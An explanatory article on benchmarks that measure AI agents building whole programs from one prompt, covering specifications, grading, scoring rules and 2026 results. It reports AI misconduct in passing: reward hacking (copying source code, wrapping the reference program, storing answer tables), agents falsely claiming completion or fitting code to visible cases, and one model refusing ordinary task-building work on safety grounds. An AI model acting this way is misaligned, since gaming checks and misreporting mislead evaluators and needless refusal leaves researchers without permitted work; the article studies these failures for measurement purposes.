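# Measuring AI capability on end-to-end software generation from a single prompt

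## What building a program from one prompt means and how the result is scored

In end-to-end software generation, an AI system builds a complete, working program from a written description, and no person writes or corrects code along the way. These systems are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. They have written short pieces of code since about 2021. By 2026 they were writing whole applications, and several research groups had published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure) to measure how reliably they do it. The benchmarks differ in what the model receives at the start and in what counts as a finished program, so the same 60% score on two of them can reflect quite different abilities.

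### One instruction, then hours of work

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. It does this in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and researchers count them to gauge how much work a run took. To build software, the model also needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory, limits and a workspace. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop inside a harness, running commands, editing files and reading the results until it submits its work.

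Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness can affect the result a good deal. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 17 building tasks in two harnesses, and it solved 15 in one and 12 in the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11. Each model attempted each task only once in each harness, so luck may explain part of the gap.

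A *from-scratch build* is a task that starts from an empty workspace. The *specification* is the text, and sometimes the example program, that defines what the agent must build. "One prompt" means one human instruction, after which the agent may issue hundreds of commands before it submits anything. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), a test of building web applications, gives the agent up to five hours and tells it that it cannot interact with the user at any point. Runs in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 27.2 million tokens. One run in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which agents rebuild command-line programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

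A single prompt can be long. The average requirements document in *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) is about 18,800 tokens, enough to fill dozens of printed pages.

### From single functions to whole programs

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, the first widely used test of this kind, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It has 164 handwritten problems, each requiring one Python function and checked by 7.7 tests on average. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 real Python projects and asked models to change the existing code so that the projects' tests would pass. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked,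 was 80.9%. Benchmarks for whole programs began to appear in large numbers in December 2025.

An 80% score on repairs did not show whether a model could build a program from scratch. The average reference solution in SWE-bench changes 32.8 lines in a codebase that averages 438,000, and other programmers have already written the rest. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the questions a programmer faces before writing any code: which language and build system to use, how to organize the code, which data structures should represent the program's main objects, and how to detect and report errors. A repair seldom raises any of these questions. *ProjDevBench* (2026) includes both kinds of work, and classes completing a half-built project as "Easy" and creating a new one as "Hard".

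A program's length adds its own difficulty. Chen and colleagues chained simple text operations and found that each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. Codex is long obsolete, and current models' pass rates surely fall far more slowly, but a whole program has many steps. Models with similar scores on SWE-bench can also differ widely at building applications. In early 2026, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench, but Tran and colleagues report a gap of 42.7 points at building web applications.

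### Three kinds of specification

At minimum, a benchmark supplies a short description in the words of a non-technical customer. One example from Vibe Code Bench describes a small social network where members publish posts of up to 280 characters, follow each other, and sort their feed by "Newest" or "Trending". The description doesn't specify the database tables, the screen layouts or the meaning of "Trending", so the agent decides these. The harness instructions do fix the main technologies so that every application runs in the same way. The check on "Trending" is also loose, requiring only that an older post with one like rank above a newer post with none, so many formulas would pass.

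A requirements document specifies much more. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, the document describes an existing Python library (code that other programs call) in four parts: an overview, supporting material that includes the expected directory structure, a guide to the classes and functions with their names, inputs and outputs, and worked examples. Zero2Repo's documents specify somewhat less. They give the required behavior and the names and arguments the tests will use to call the program, and the agent chooses the architecture, algorithms and code organization.

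Researchers disagree about how much design work such a document leaves. NL2Repo-Bench says its agents must design the architecture themselves, because the workspace contains no scaffolding. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues object that a list of classes and function headers is itself a skeleton, so benchmarks that provide one never test software design. The objection seems right about a library's public interface but is weaker about its internals, since a function's name and arguments do not dictate how to compute the answer.

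ProgramBench and MirrorCode instead give the agent a *reference program*, which is an existing program with its manual, and require the agent's version to behave the same way. The agent can run the program but cannot read its source code. The reference program completely determines the required behavior, often down to the wording of error messages, but the agent decides how to build its version. ProgramBench also lets the agent pick the programming language, while MirrorCode assigns one. Much of the difficulty is in finding out what the program does, because the agent has to decide which inputs to try. These tasks are limited to software that already exists. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) notes that someone who commissions new software has no finished copy to compare it with.

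### Ways of checking the finished program

The check on a generated program has to come from outside the agent, because the agent's claim that the program works is poor evidence and the tests it writes for itself are weak. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build other agents and found unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures, along with programs fitted to the cases the builder could see. *TestSuiteBench* planted faults in software, and the best agent's tests caught only 55% of them.

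*Hidden tests* are the most common method. They run the finished software on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent never sees the tests while it works. They are fast and repeatable, but they miss whatever nobody thought to test. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that when researchers added many more tests to HumanEval, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts counted.

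Tests can also fail a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions for 59.4% of these problems. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Requirements documents spell out names at such length largely to avoid this.

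*Output matching* avoids the problem of names. The evaluators run the agent's program and compare what it prints, or the files it produces, with what the reference program produced from the same inputs. The code's internal workings don't affect the result. The tests can miss errors on inputs they don't include, and they don't measure speed or memory use. In ProgramBench, a rebuilt program could run orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass.

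Testing a web application requires clicking through it. Vibe Code Bench does this with a *browser agent*, a second AI model that opens the application, follows written steps such as publishing a post and looking for it in the feed, and marks each step as passed or failed. The result depends heavily on which model does the marking. Tran and colleagues had three people and four models grade the same applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's regular grader, agreed with the human reviewers on 86% of steps on average, and GPT-5.2 on 36%. The human reviewers agreed with each other on 89% to 94%. Even a good browser agent can check only what is visible in the browser, and the benchmark does not measure code quality, security or visual design.

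A *model as judge* reads the code or the record of the agent's work and scores it against written criteria. It can assess qualities that tests cannot, such as clarity. Anthropic warns that these judgments vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Results from ProgramBench lend some support to this warning. When nine model judges inspected runs for cheating, they disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models.

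The remaining option is to have people judge the programs. Anthropic treats expert human judgment as the gold standard but says it is expensive and slow. *Human preference*, where people try two programs and choose one, has the further weakness that it only shows which program people liked better. The winner may still lose data or expose passwords in ways that a few minutes of use would not reveal.

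Some benchmarks combine scoring methods. On several tasks, SWE-Marathon scores the agent's program with both ordinary tests and a model that operates the program on screen, and uses the lower result.

### Strict and partial credit

Most of these methods yield a list of checks passed and failed, and there are two ways to turn the list into a score. Suppose a program has 100 independent features and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. On average 99% of the features work. But the chance that all 100 work in the same program is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

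0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So partial credit gives this agent 99%, and strict credit, which counts only perfect programs, gives it about 37%.

The strict score is also far more sensitive near the top. When each feature works 95% of the time, fewer than one program in a hundred is perfect. When each works 99.9% of the time, about 90% of programs are perfect, though the average score has risen by only about five percentage points. A sudden jump in the strict score can therefore come from a modest gain in reliability, and the strict score can stay at zero for a long time while reliability steadily improves.

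Real features are not independent. If login is broken, every feature that requires it fails too. In Vibe Code Bench, the top model in early 2026 most often produced applications that passed either almost none or nearly all of their checks. This clustering brings the strict score closer to the average than the formula implies. Near misses are still common. In Zero2Repo, 95 of the 121 failed submissions that received a complete verdict had passed at least 90% of the hidden tests.

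The strict measure, usually called the *resolved rate*, is the share of tasks, or of attempts at them, that pass every required check. ProgramBench adds an *almost-resolved rate*, the share of tasks on which at least 95% of the hidden tests pass. It treats softer measures with caution because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. A failed test can also reflect a minor problem. In MirrorCode, the best rebuilds of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one unusual case of a rarely used command, so they did not count as solved under the strict rule.

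### Repeated attempts, contamination and reward hacking

The same agent can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday at the same task. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and researchers estimate it as the share of attempts that do. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, Chen and colleagues estimate it as

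pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Take five attempts with two successes. Pass@1 is 40%. For pass@3, only one of the ten possible sets of three attempts contains no success, which gives 90%.

The choice of k can greatly affect the score. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, but someone still needs a test to pick out the attempt that worked. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a person who gives one instruction and receives one program. Consistent success is harder still. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Success rates like these are also used to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

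*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test material or the program it must rebuild. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Benchmarks that ask agents to rebuild open-source software have the same problem, since models have very likely read the originals. The Zero2Repo team deliberately chose famous projects for its first 11 tasks to see whether agents could rebuild even programs they had plausibly seen. In MirrorCode, agents rebuilt several programs that had passed a screen for memorization and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of it. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may contribute to the results but does not dominate them.

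*Reward hacking* is getting a passing score without doing the intended work. An agent might copy the original source code from the internet, submit a thin wrapper that calls the reference program, or store a table of expected answers. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access in ProgramBench and told them not to cheat, the judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the models, mostly for looking up source code. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed. Desai and colleagues found reward hacking in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon runs. They distinguish between attempted exploits, exploits present in the submitted program, and exploits that earn a pass, which are the only ones that inflate a score.

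Benchmark designers defend against cheating by cutting off internet access, hiding the tests, and scoring the program in a separate environment without the reference program. Epoch AI tested these defenses in MirrorCode by instructing agents to cheat, and no agent succeeded against the current setup.

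## Web applications built from a short description: Vibe Code Bench

Vibe Code Bench measures how well an agent can turn a page of plain English into a working web application. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, released it in November 2025. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes software to a model and uses the result without reading the code. Krishnan (2025) writes in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that earlier benchmarks mostly measured how well AI could help engineers, and that the company wanted to test what it could do for everyone else. According to Krishnan, fewer than 0.5% of people can program, but nearly everyone can describe an application in words a model can use.

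### The specification and the workspace

Vals AI keeps all 100 of the benchmark's specifications private. Fifty are for validation, and the published scores come from the other 50. Language models generated the first ideas from consulting case studies, freelance jobs and startup products. Product managers and software engineers then reviewed every specification. Krishnan describes the length as a compromise between the shorter descriptions people usually type into an app builder and much longer professional requirements documents. The specifications are still clear enough that independent developers could each pass all the tests.

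Zeeter, the small social network mentioned in the previous section, is a published example. Its specification of about 300 words distinguishes guests, who can only read, from members, who can post. It then lists five groups of features (profiles, posts, the feed, social interactions and notifications) and ends with the main things a user should be able to do, such as "create a post, edit it, and delete it".

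The agent also receives several pages of technical instructions, the same for every application. It must use React, a library for building the visible part of a website, and Supabase, a service that provides the database, user accounts and file storage. Payments go through the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, so no money moves. A program called MailHog catches outgoing emails. The agent must also start the application and try it in a browser before submitting. Krishnan's team added many of these rules after watching models choose technologies they could not set up, or submit applications that would not start. The rules keep the test fair, but they also spare the agent decisions that a developer with only the customer's page would have to make.

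Krishnan explains that the team set a five-hour limit instead of limiting steps because a time limit also applies to human developers and to commercial agents whose steps outsiders cannot count. Some early runs hit the limit in the middle of a feature and scored zero, so the agent now gets a warning when 30 minutes remain.

### From clicks to a score

Each specification comes with about ten *workflows*, which are tests written as instructions for a person using the application. The 964 workflows contain 10,131 *substeps*. A browser agent operates the finished application and marks each substep. The team first hoped to use unit tests, which call individual functions in the code, but the specifications would then have had to include function names, which customers don't provide.

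One of Zeeter's ten workflows checks whether members can follow each other. The browser agent

1. signs up as a first member,
2. publishes a post,
3. signs out,
4. signs up as a second member,
5. opens the first member's profile,
6. follows that member and checks that the application shows it,
7. opens the home feed and looks for the first member's post,
8. signs out,
9. signs back in as the first member,
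10. opens the notifications page,
11. looks for a notice about the new follower.

An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over the 50 test applications. Since November 23, 2026, a workflow has passed only if every substep succeeds, whereas previously at least 90% had to succeed.

Suppose an agent builds a version of Zeeter with only two faults. The notifications page opens but is always empty, and a search for a hashtag finds nothing. The workflow above then fails at step 11, and the workflow that checks likes and comments also fails only at its last step. The search workflow fails at one of its seven steps.

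| Workflow | Substeps passed | 90% rule | Every substep required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a member | 10 of 11 (91%) | pass | fail |
| Like and comment | 10 of 11 (91%) | pass | fail |
| Search | 6 of 7 (86%) | fail | fail |
| The other seven | all | pass | pass |
| **Application score** | 77 of 80 (96%) | **90%** | **70%** |

The old rule was uneven because it allowed a failed substep only in workflows with ten or more substeps, and seven of Zeeter's ten workflows have fewer. So the application lost a tenth of its score for the broken hashtag search but nothing for the missing notifications, although notifications are one of the five feature groups in the specification. Krishnan says the team chose 90% because human testers agreed with each other about that often.

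All ten workflows also begin with signing up, so a broken sign-up form means a score of zero.

### Results in March 2026

In March 2026, Tran and colleagues published results for 16 models. The table shows eight of them, with the average cost and time to build one application.

| Model | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 min |
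| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | $17.75 | 83 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | $5.91 | 26 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | $3.83 | 20 min |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2% | $0.94 | 13 min |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2% | $0.21 | 9 min |

Tran and colleagues report a best score of 58% in their conference summary. This matches Claude Opus 4.6's score, so the summary probably predates the GPT-5.3-Codex result.

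More expensive and longer runs generally scored higher, but GLM-5 was the most expensive to run and scored poorly. The published margins of error for the six lowest-scoring models range from 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, and margins are wider for scores near the middle of the scale. With 50 applications, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of a 62% average can be as large as seven points, and it is closest to that when most applications score either very high or very low. GPT-5.3-Codex's four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that it was better at building applications, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is not in doubt.

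The variation comes from both building and grading. To separate them, the researchers took six specifications and three models, had each model build each application five times, and also graded one fixed set of each model's applications five times. Building accounted for 74% to 93% of the variation, depending on the model. A single round of building can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixed set of six applications averaged 37.6% over the repeated gradings, but its five rounds of building averaged 19.4%. An average over 50 applications is much steadier than an average over six, but the result for a person who wants a single application still depends heavily on luck.

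Applications that needed outside services were much harder to build. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on the 37 applications that needed neither email nor payments, and 30% on the seven that needed both. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64% and 42%. GPT-5.3-Codex led overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the applications that needed both services, which most resemble business software.

Only 8.8% of applications from the five best models passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. Among the five worst models, 73.2% of applications passed none, and 14.0% did not start. Better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their applications failed completely, and much less because their working applications were more polished.

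The researchers also sorted the failed workflows of applications that did start. In 46.7% of cases, the agent had left out a feature the specification required. Another 20.4% involved sign-up, login or user roles. In 14.8%, the application refused an action it should have allowed, most often because the agent had misconfigured the database rules for who may read or change records. Display or navigation faults made up 6.0%, and wrong data or faulty server logic 1.9%. The remaining 10.2% fit no category. The 1.9% may be an underestimate, since a browser agent sees a wrong database record only if a test happens to display it.

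Models that tested their own applications in a browser more often tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the number of browser uses per application correlated with score at r = 0.72 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The correlation stayed at 0.72 after controlling for running time, so longer runs alone don't explain it. The number of edits had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.09).

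Sixteen models are a small sample, and a more capable model may be better at both testing and building. Making a weak model test as often as a strong one would settle this, but nobody has done it. Still, every agent was given the same instruction to test, and the weaker ones often stopped early. Krishnan saw the same pattern at the first release, when models from the Chinese developers of Qwen and GLM beat Gemini 2.5 and the Grok models, mainly because they tested their applications before submitting them.

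### Three versions and the score in December 2026

Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Version 1.0 dates from November 2025. Version 1.1, from February 24, 2026, fixed various problems that made models fail unfairly. Its specifications are clearer about logins and some of the tested features. The browser agent has better tools for elements such as date pickers, waits for slow pages, and has sample files to upload. Vals AI then reran all models from scratch. The March results use this version.

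Scores on version 1.1 rose quickly. GPT-5.1, a leading model when the benchmark came out, scores 24.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 61.8% in March. By November 11, 2026, Tran and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5.2 first at 93.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 92.4% and Gemini 4 Argon third at 91.9%. GPT-5.3-Codex had dropped to 63rd of 129 entries. No model consistently built applications that passed every test, however.

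Costs fell faster than scores rose. Claude Fable 5.2 took 41 minutes and cost $22 per application. The October release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 87.7% at 58 cents per application. Muse Ember scored 83.7%, well above the best result in March, at about five cents and less than three minutes per application. Grading an application costs $10 to $20, so Vals AI now spends far more on grading many models' applications than on generating them.

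The November table also lists results for some models in more than one harness. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% in OpenHands, the open-source harness the benchmark normally uses, 67.4% in Factory, and 58.2% in OpenAI's own Codex. It cost $16.66 per application in OpenHands and $3.63 in Codex, so the lower Codex score may partly come from shorter runs.

About ten models scored close to or above 90%, so the scores no longer separated the leaders well. On November 23, Vals AI introduced version 1.1.1, which requires every substep to pass and adds a second judge that reviews failures. The company regraded the existing applications instead of having the models build new ones. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%. The same applications had earned it 93.8% under the old rules, so the ten-point drop came from the change in grading. Reviewing failures can presumably only raise scores, so the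 stricter substep rule alone must have lowered the score by more than ten points.

The second judge matters because the new rule magnifies grading errors. Suppose the browser agent tests a flawless application whose workflows have ten substeps each, and wrongly fails 1% of substeps at random. Under the 90% rule, a workflow fails only if it has at least two such errors, which happens in about 0.4% of workflows. Under the new rule, a single error is enough, so nearly 10% of workflows fail, and without a careful review the application might score around 90%.

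### Errors the browser agent makes and faults it cannot see

In the comparison described in the previous section, Tran and colleagues had people and models grade 18 applications with 1,401 substeps. Each application was tested by two of the three human graders. Pairs of graders agreed on 31.8% to 93.6% of substeps, with the lowest agreement between GPT-5.2 and one of the people and the highest between two of the people.

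GPT-5.2 agreed with the human reviewers 36% of the time on average, which is worse than chance, since two graders tossing coins would agree about half the time. It was one of the better models at building applications in March, so a model that builds applications well evidently doesn't always test them well in this setup.

When a person and the browser agent disagree, the person may be wrong. Krishnan reports that the agent was often more persistent than the human testers and found working features that they had marked as missing. Still, agreement can be higher than the 86% reached by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the regular grader. *Vibench*, another 2026 benchmark of this kind, reports 99% agreement between its automatic grader and human experts.

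A bigger problem for interpreting current scores is that the human check used applications from models that scored between 32% and 54% on the benchmark. When an application mostly works, the grading errors that matter are substeps wrongly marked as failed, and an overall agreement rate does not separate these from substeps wrongly marked as passed. Grader errors could account for some of the 16 points Claude Fable 5.2 is missing, and a new human check on recent applications would show how many.

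The workflows also leave out requirements that a browser agent could have tested. Zeeter's specification allows members to edit and delete "only their own posts". In the workflow for this rule, the browser agent creates, edits and deletes a post as one member but never tries to edit or delete another member's post, so an application that let every member delete every post would pass.

Database permissions have a similar gap. The score drops if an agent makes them so strict that legitimate actions fail, but nearly every workflow still passes if they are too loose, even though private data may be open to anyone who sends requests directly to the database. Appearance doesn't affect the score either. Krishnan found that most of the early applications by Qwen and GLM had no visual styling, yet scored about as well as styled ones.

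Poor code quality is invisible in a browser too, but it makes the application harder to change later. Vibench tested this by having models add features to a stable codebase, which proved easier than building from scratch. Seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend code they had written themselves. In Vibench's strict scoring of first attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 built a fully correct application 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42% of the time.

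### People as judges

People notice ugliness and confusing menus even when no written test checks for them. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) compared three commercial app builders, Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio. In September 2025 they gave each builder the same 96 prompts, which produced 288 applications. After excluding careless participants, they had 205 raters, some with technical backgrounds and some without. Each rater used and scored two applications separately, then saw them side by side and chose between them.

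The two methods gave opposite results. When raters judged applications separately, Firebase Studio scored lowest for ease of use, at 3.68 out of 5, against 3.81 for Bolt and 3.85 for Replit. When they compared applications side by side, it came first. Raters found it easier to use in 42.5% of its comparisons, against 31.7% for Bolt and 26.0% for Replit. It also led on trust and on both questions about appearance. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that only side-by-side comparison is reliable, because separate ratings hardly distinguished the three builders.

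The data don't fully support that conclusion. Side-by-side comparison did produce clearer differences, but it may also have drawn raters' attention to looks, and the study doesn't show which ranking better predicts how well the applications would serve someone over a month. The differences were also modest. The average win rate was about 33%, compared with the 50% it would be if every comparison had a winner, so raters had no preference in roughly a third of comparisons.

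The study also left broken applications out of the ranking, whereas Vibe Code Bench gives a score of zero to an application that doesn't load. Raters reported that only 65% to 68% of the study's applications appeared on screen, and the 1,071 comparisons include only pairs in which both applications appeared. Some of the failures may come from the setup, because the researchers moved all the applications from the builders' own platforms to Quome Cloud. Quome funded the work, employs most of the researchers, and has its own app generator.

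People can also grade against a checklist, which leaves less room for taste. For AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, two developers tested six applications from each of ten tools in their December 2025 versions. Orchids, a web-based app builder, scored highest, with 76.8% of the required features. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reached 67.5%, but the same model scores 20.6% on version 1.1 of Vibe Code Bench. The two benchmarks use different applications and harnesses, and App-Bench counts the best of three attempts and gives a point for each working feature. Neither score is a general measure of how much of an application Opus 4.5 can build.

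### How votes become a rating

Preference arenas collect human comparisons on a much larger scale. In the best-known arena for web development, as Epoch AI describes it in *Text Arena (Coding)*, a user requested a web page, two anonymous models each produced one, and the user voted for the better result. Each model returned a single file of interface code with no database, so the task was far smaller than building a Vibe Code Bench application. By June 2026, according to Arena (2026), the tasks also included agentic work with tools.

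The arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every competitor one number for its strength. On the scale familiar from chess, where the numbers are called Elo ratings, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gave ratings of 1797 for GPT-6 Astra and 1762 for Claude Fable 5.1. The lead of 35 points gives

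1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)) ≈ 0.55

so users would choose GPT-6 Astra in about 55 of 100 comparisons and Claude Fable 5.1 in the other 45. On version 1.1 of Vibe Code Bench the two were practically tied, with 89.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.3% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The arena calculates in the other direction, from votes to ratings. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. If B beats C equally often, C is rated another 70 points lower. The model then predicts that A would beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no user has compared them. Real votes are never this consistent, so the arena chooses the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable.

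Ratings based on few votes are uncertain. In January 2026, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) rated the leading model 1511, plus or minus 10 points, from 5,730 votes. The runner-up had 1481, plus or minus 17, from 1,647 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from second to fifth.

Several models appear in both the arena's June 19, 2026 table and the November table for Vibe Code Bench version 1.1, though possibly with different settings. Claude Fable 5 led the arena table with a rating of 1654 and scored 90.4% on Vibe Code Bench. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula to each model's rating.

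| Model | Arena rating | Expected share of votes against Claude Fable 5 | Vibe Code Bench v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1593 | 41% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 1530 | 33% | 47.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1505 | 30% | 47.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1471 | 26% | 34.1% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 1432 | 22% | 42.2% |
| Laguna XS.2 | 1299 | 11% | 5.2% |

The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order, which is some evidence that both track a real ability. But Laguna XS.2 can barely build a working application from a Vibe Code Bench specification, and users would still prefer it to Claude Fable 5 about one time in nine. Many arena requests are probably simple enough for a weak model. Ratings also show only how models compare with each other, so they could all stay the same even if every model became twice as reliable.

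## Software libraries built from a requirements document: NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo

Unlike a web application, a software library has no screens for a browser agent to click through. Other programs use it by calling its functions, so a test can run only if those functions have the names and inputs used in the test. Benchmarks for libraries therefore start from longer and more precise documents than the page of plain English in Vibe Code Bench. The agent gets the document and an empty workspace, and must deliver a *repository*, the complete folder of a project's code and configuration, that other programs can use.

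### Documents written backward from finished code

ByteDance and several universities released *NL2Repo-Bench* in December 2025. Its 104 tasks come from existing Python libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines. Human annotators ran each library's tests and kept only the libraries that passed all of them. A scanning tool then listed every class, function and constant with its file and signature (name, inputs and outputs). The annotators described each item in words and added the library's full directory layout, leaving out the tests. Coding agents then tried the tasks, and a senior engineer checked whether their failures came from gaps in the requirements document.

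The original project's tests determine the score. The project's developers wrote them to catch real faults, the original code passes all of them, and scoring doesn't rely on a model's judgment. But the tests call functions by name, so if the requirements document omits even one of those functions, it can be impossible to pass every test.

In the first results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude Code harness scored highest, passing an average of only 40.2% of tests. It passed 51.8% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those above 4,000. No model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries. GPT-5 averaged only 21.7%, partly because it often stopped to request confirmation and received no reply. On 84.5% of tasks it never indicated that the work was finished, so its score reflects this tendency to stop as well as a lack of skill.

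Many generated libraries failed before any of their logic ran. Agents left out the `__init__.py` files that mark a folder as a Python package, or wrote modules that could not import each other. Some agents gave functions or class attributes different names from those the tests used. Some models kept editing files without running anything, and errors accumulated until they were hard to trace. The researchers don't report how often each fault occurred, so it is unclear which caused the most failures.

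Average scores rose in 2026. That summer, the comparison table in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* model card listed scores of 69.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 54.2 for the DeepSeek model.

### Why complete passes stayed rare

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reran NL2Repo-Bench on 13 newer models without internet access, counting only complete passes. Eleven of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8, scored near 10%. The exceptions were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. *CodeTeam* (2026), which divided the work among several specialized agents, had no complete passes in 520 attempts per workflow.

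Ding and colleagues suspect that the tests are part of the problem. A project's developers write tests to maintain their own code, so the tests may depend on internal helper functions that a correct rebuild doesn't need. For their benchmark of 186 tasks, they had engineers and a language model write new tests that use only public functions. They then wrote specifications covering exactly what the tests check. Claude Opus 5 passed every test on 67.7% of these tasks.

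Zero2Repo's tasks come from projects that are typically larger than NL2Repo-Bench's. The median original project has 7,360 lines, while only 32 of NL2Repo-Bench's 104 libraries have 4,000 or more. But Zero2Repo's tasks leave out minor features and have a median of just 38 hidden tests, so there are fewer chances to fail. The comparison supports the suspicion that some NL2Repo-Bench failures were unfair, but it doesn't show how many.

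An experiment in *NL2Repo-Bench* supports this. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tests in advance, its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4% and its complete passes rose from 3 to 18. Some of that gain probably came from details in the tests that the documents lacked, but some must also have come from the chance to check its own work, which would help even with a perfect document.

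### Zero2Repo's pipeline

Yang and colleagues automated most of the writing in Zero2Repo. Their pipeline turns an open-source project into a task in six steps:

1. The team picks a project that installs cleanly and has tests, and fixes the exact version.
2. Language models read its code, manual and tests, and write two documents. The requirements document describes each feature, including boundary cases and failures. The *interface contract* lists the names, arguments, return types and error types through which the tests will use the software.
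3. The models rewrite the original tests to use only what the contract lists.
4. Neutral names replace the real ones, so that the parser tomli becomes "Tomlparse".
5. The original code, adapted to the new names, must pass every test, and deliberately broken versions must fail.
6. A coding agent attempts the task, and reviewers look for tests of unstated behavior. The team fixes any defects and repeats the step until a round finds none.

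A person then spends one to two hours inspecting each task. These inspections caught several problems. For example, one set of programming tools contained a copy of the original software, which agents could have used as an answer key.

The October 2026 release has nine tasks in Python, two each in TypeScript, Go and C, and one each in C++ and Zig. The agent has two hours, cannot reach code-hosting sites, and submits by writing a one-line file. The evaluators copy its workspace to a fresh machine without a network connection and run between 80 and 585 hidden tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

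### Scores and near misses

The team tested 14 models, four of them in two harnesses. The table shows ten of the models, each in its better harness, with total time and cost for all 17 tasks as of October 18, 2026.

| Model | Harness | Solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 4 h 13 min | $80.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 9 h 35 min | $195.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 6 h 20 min | $58.54 |
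| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 3 h 45 min | $16.48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | 9 | 13 h 25 min | $85.41 |
| Grok 4.7 | Cursor | 8 | 15 h 20 min | $78.99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | 4 h 13 min | $3.36 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 6 | 29 h 21 min | $25.74 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 5 | 13 h 35 min | $84.59 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | OpenCode | 1 | 11 h 0 min | $6.87 |

GPT-6 Astra averaged about 15 minutes per task. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing because it sometimes refused to continue, for safety reasons, while the team was building tasks.

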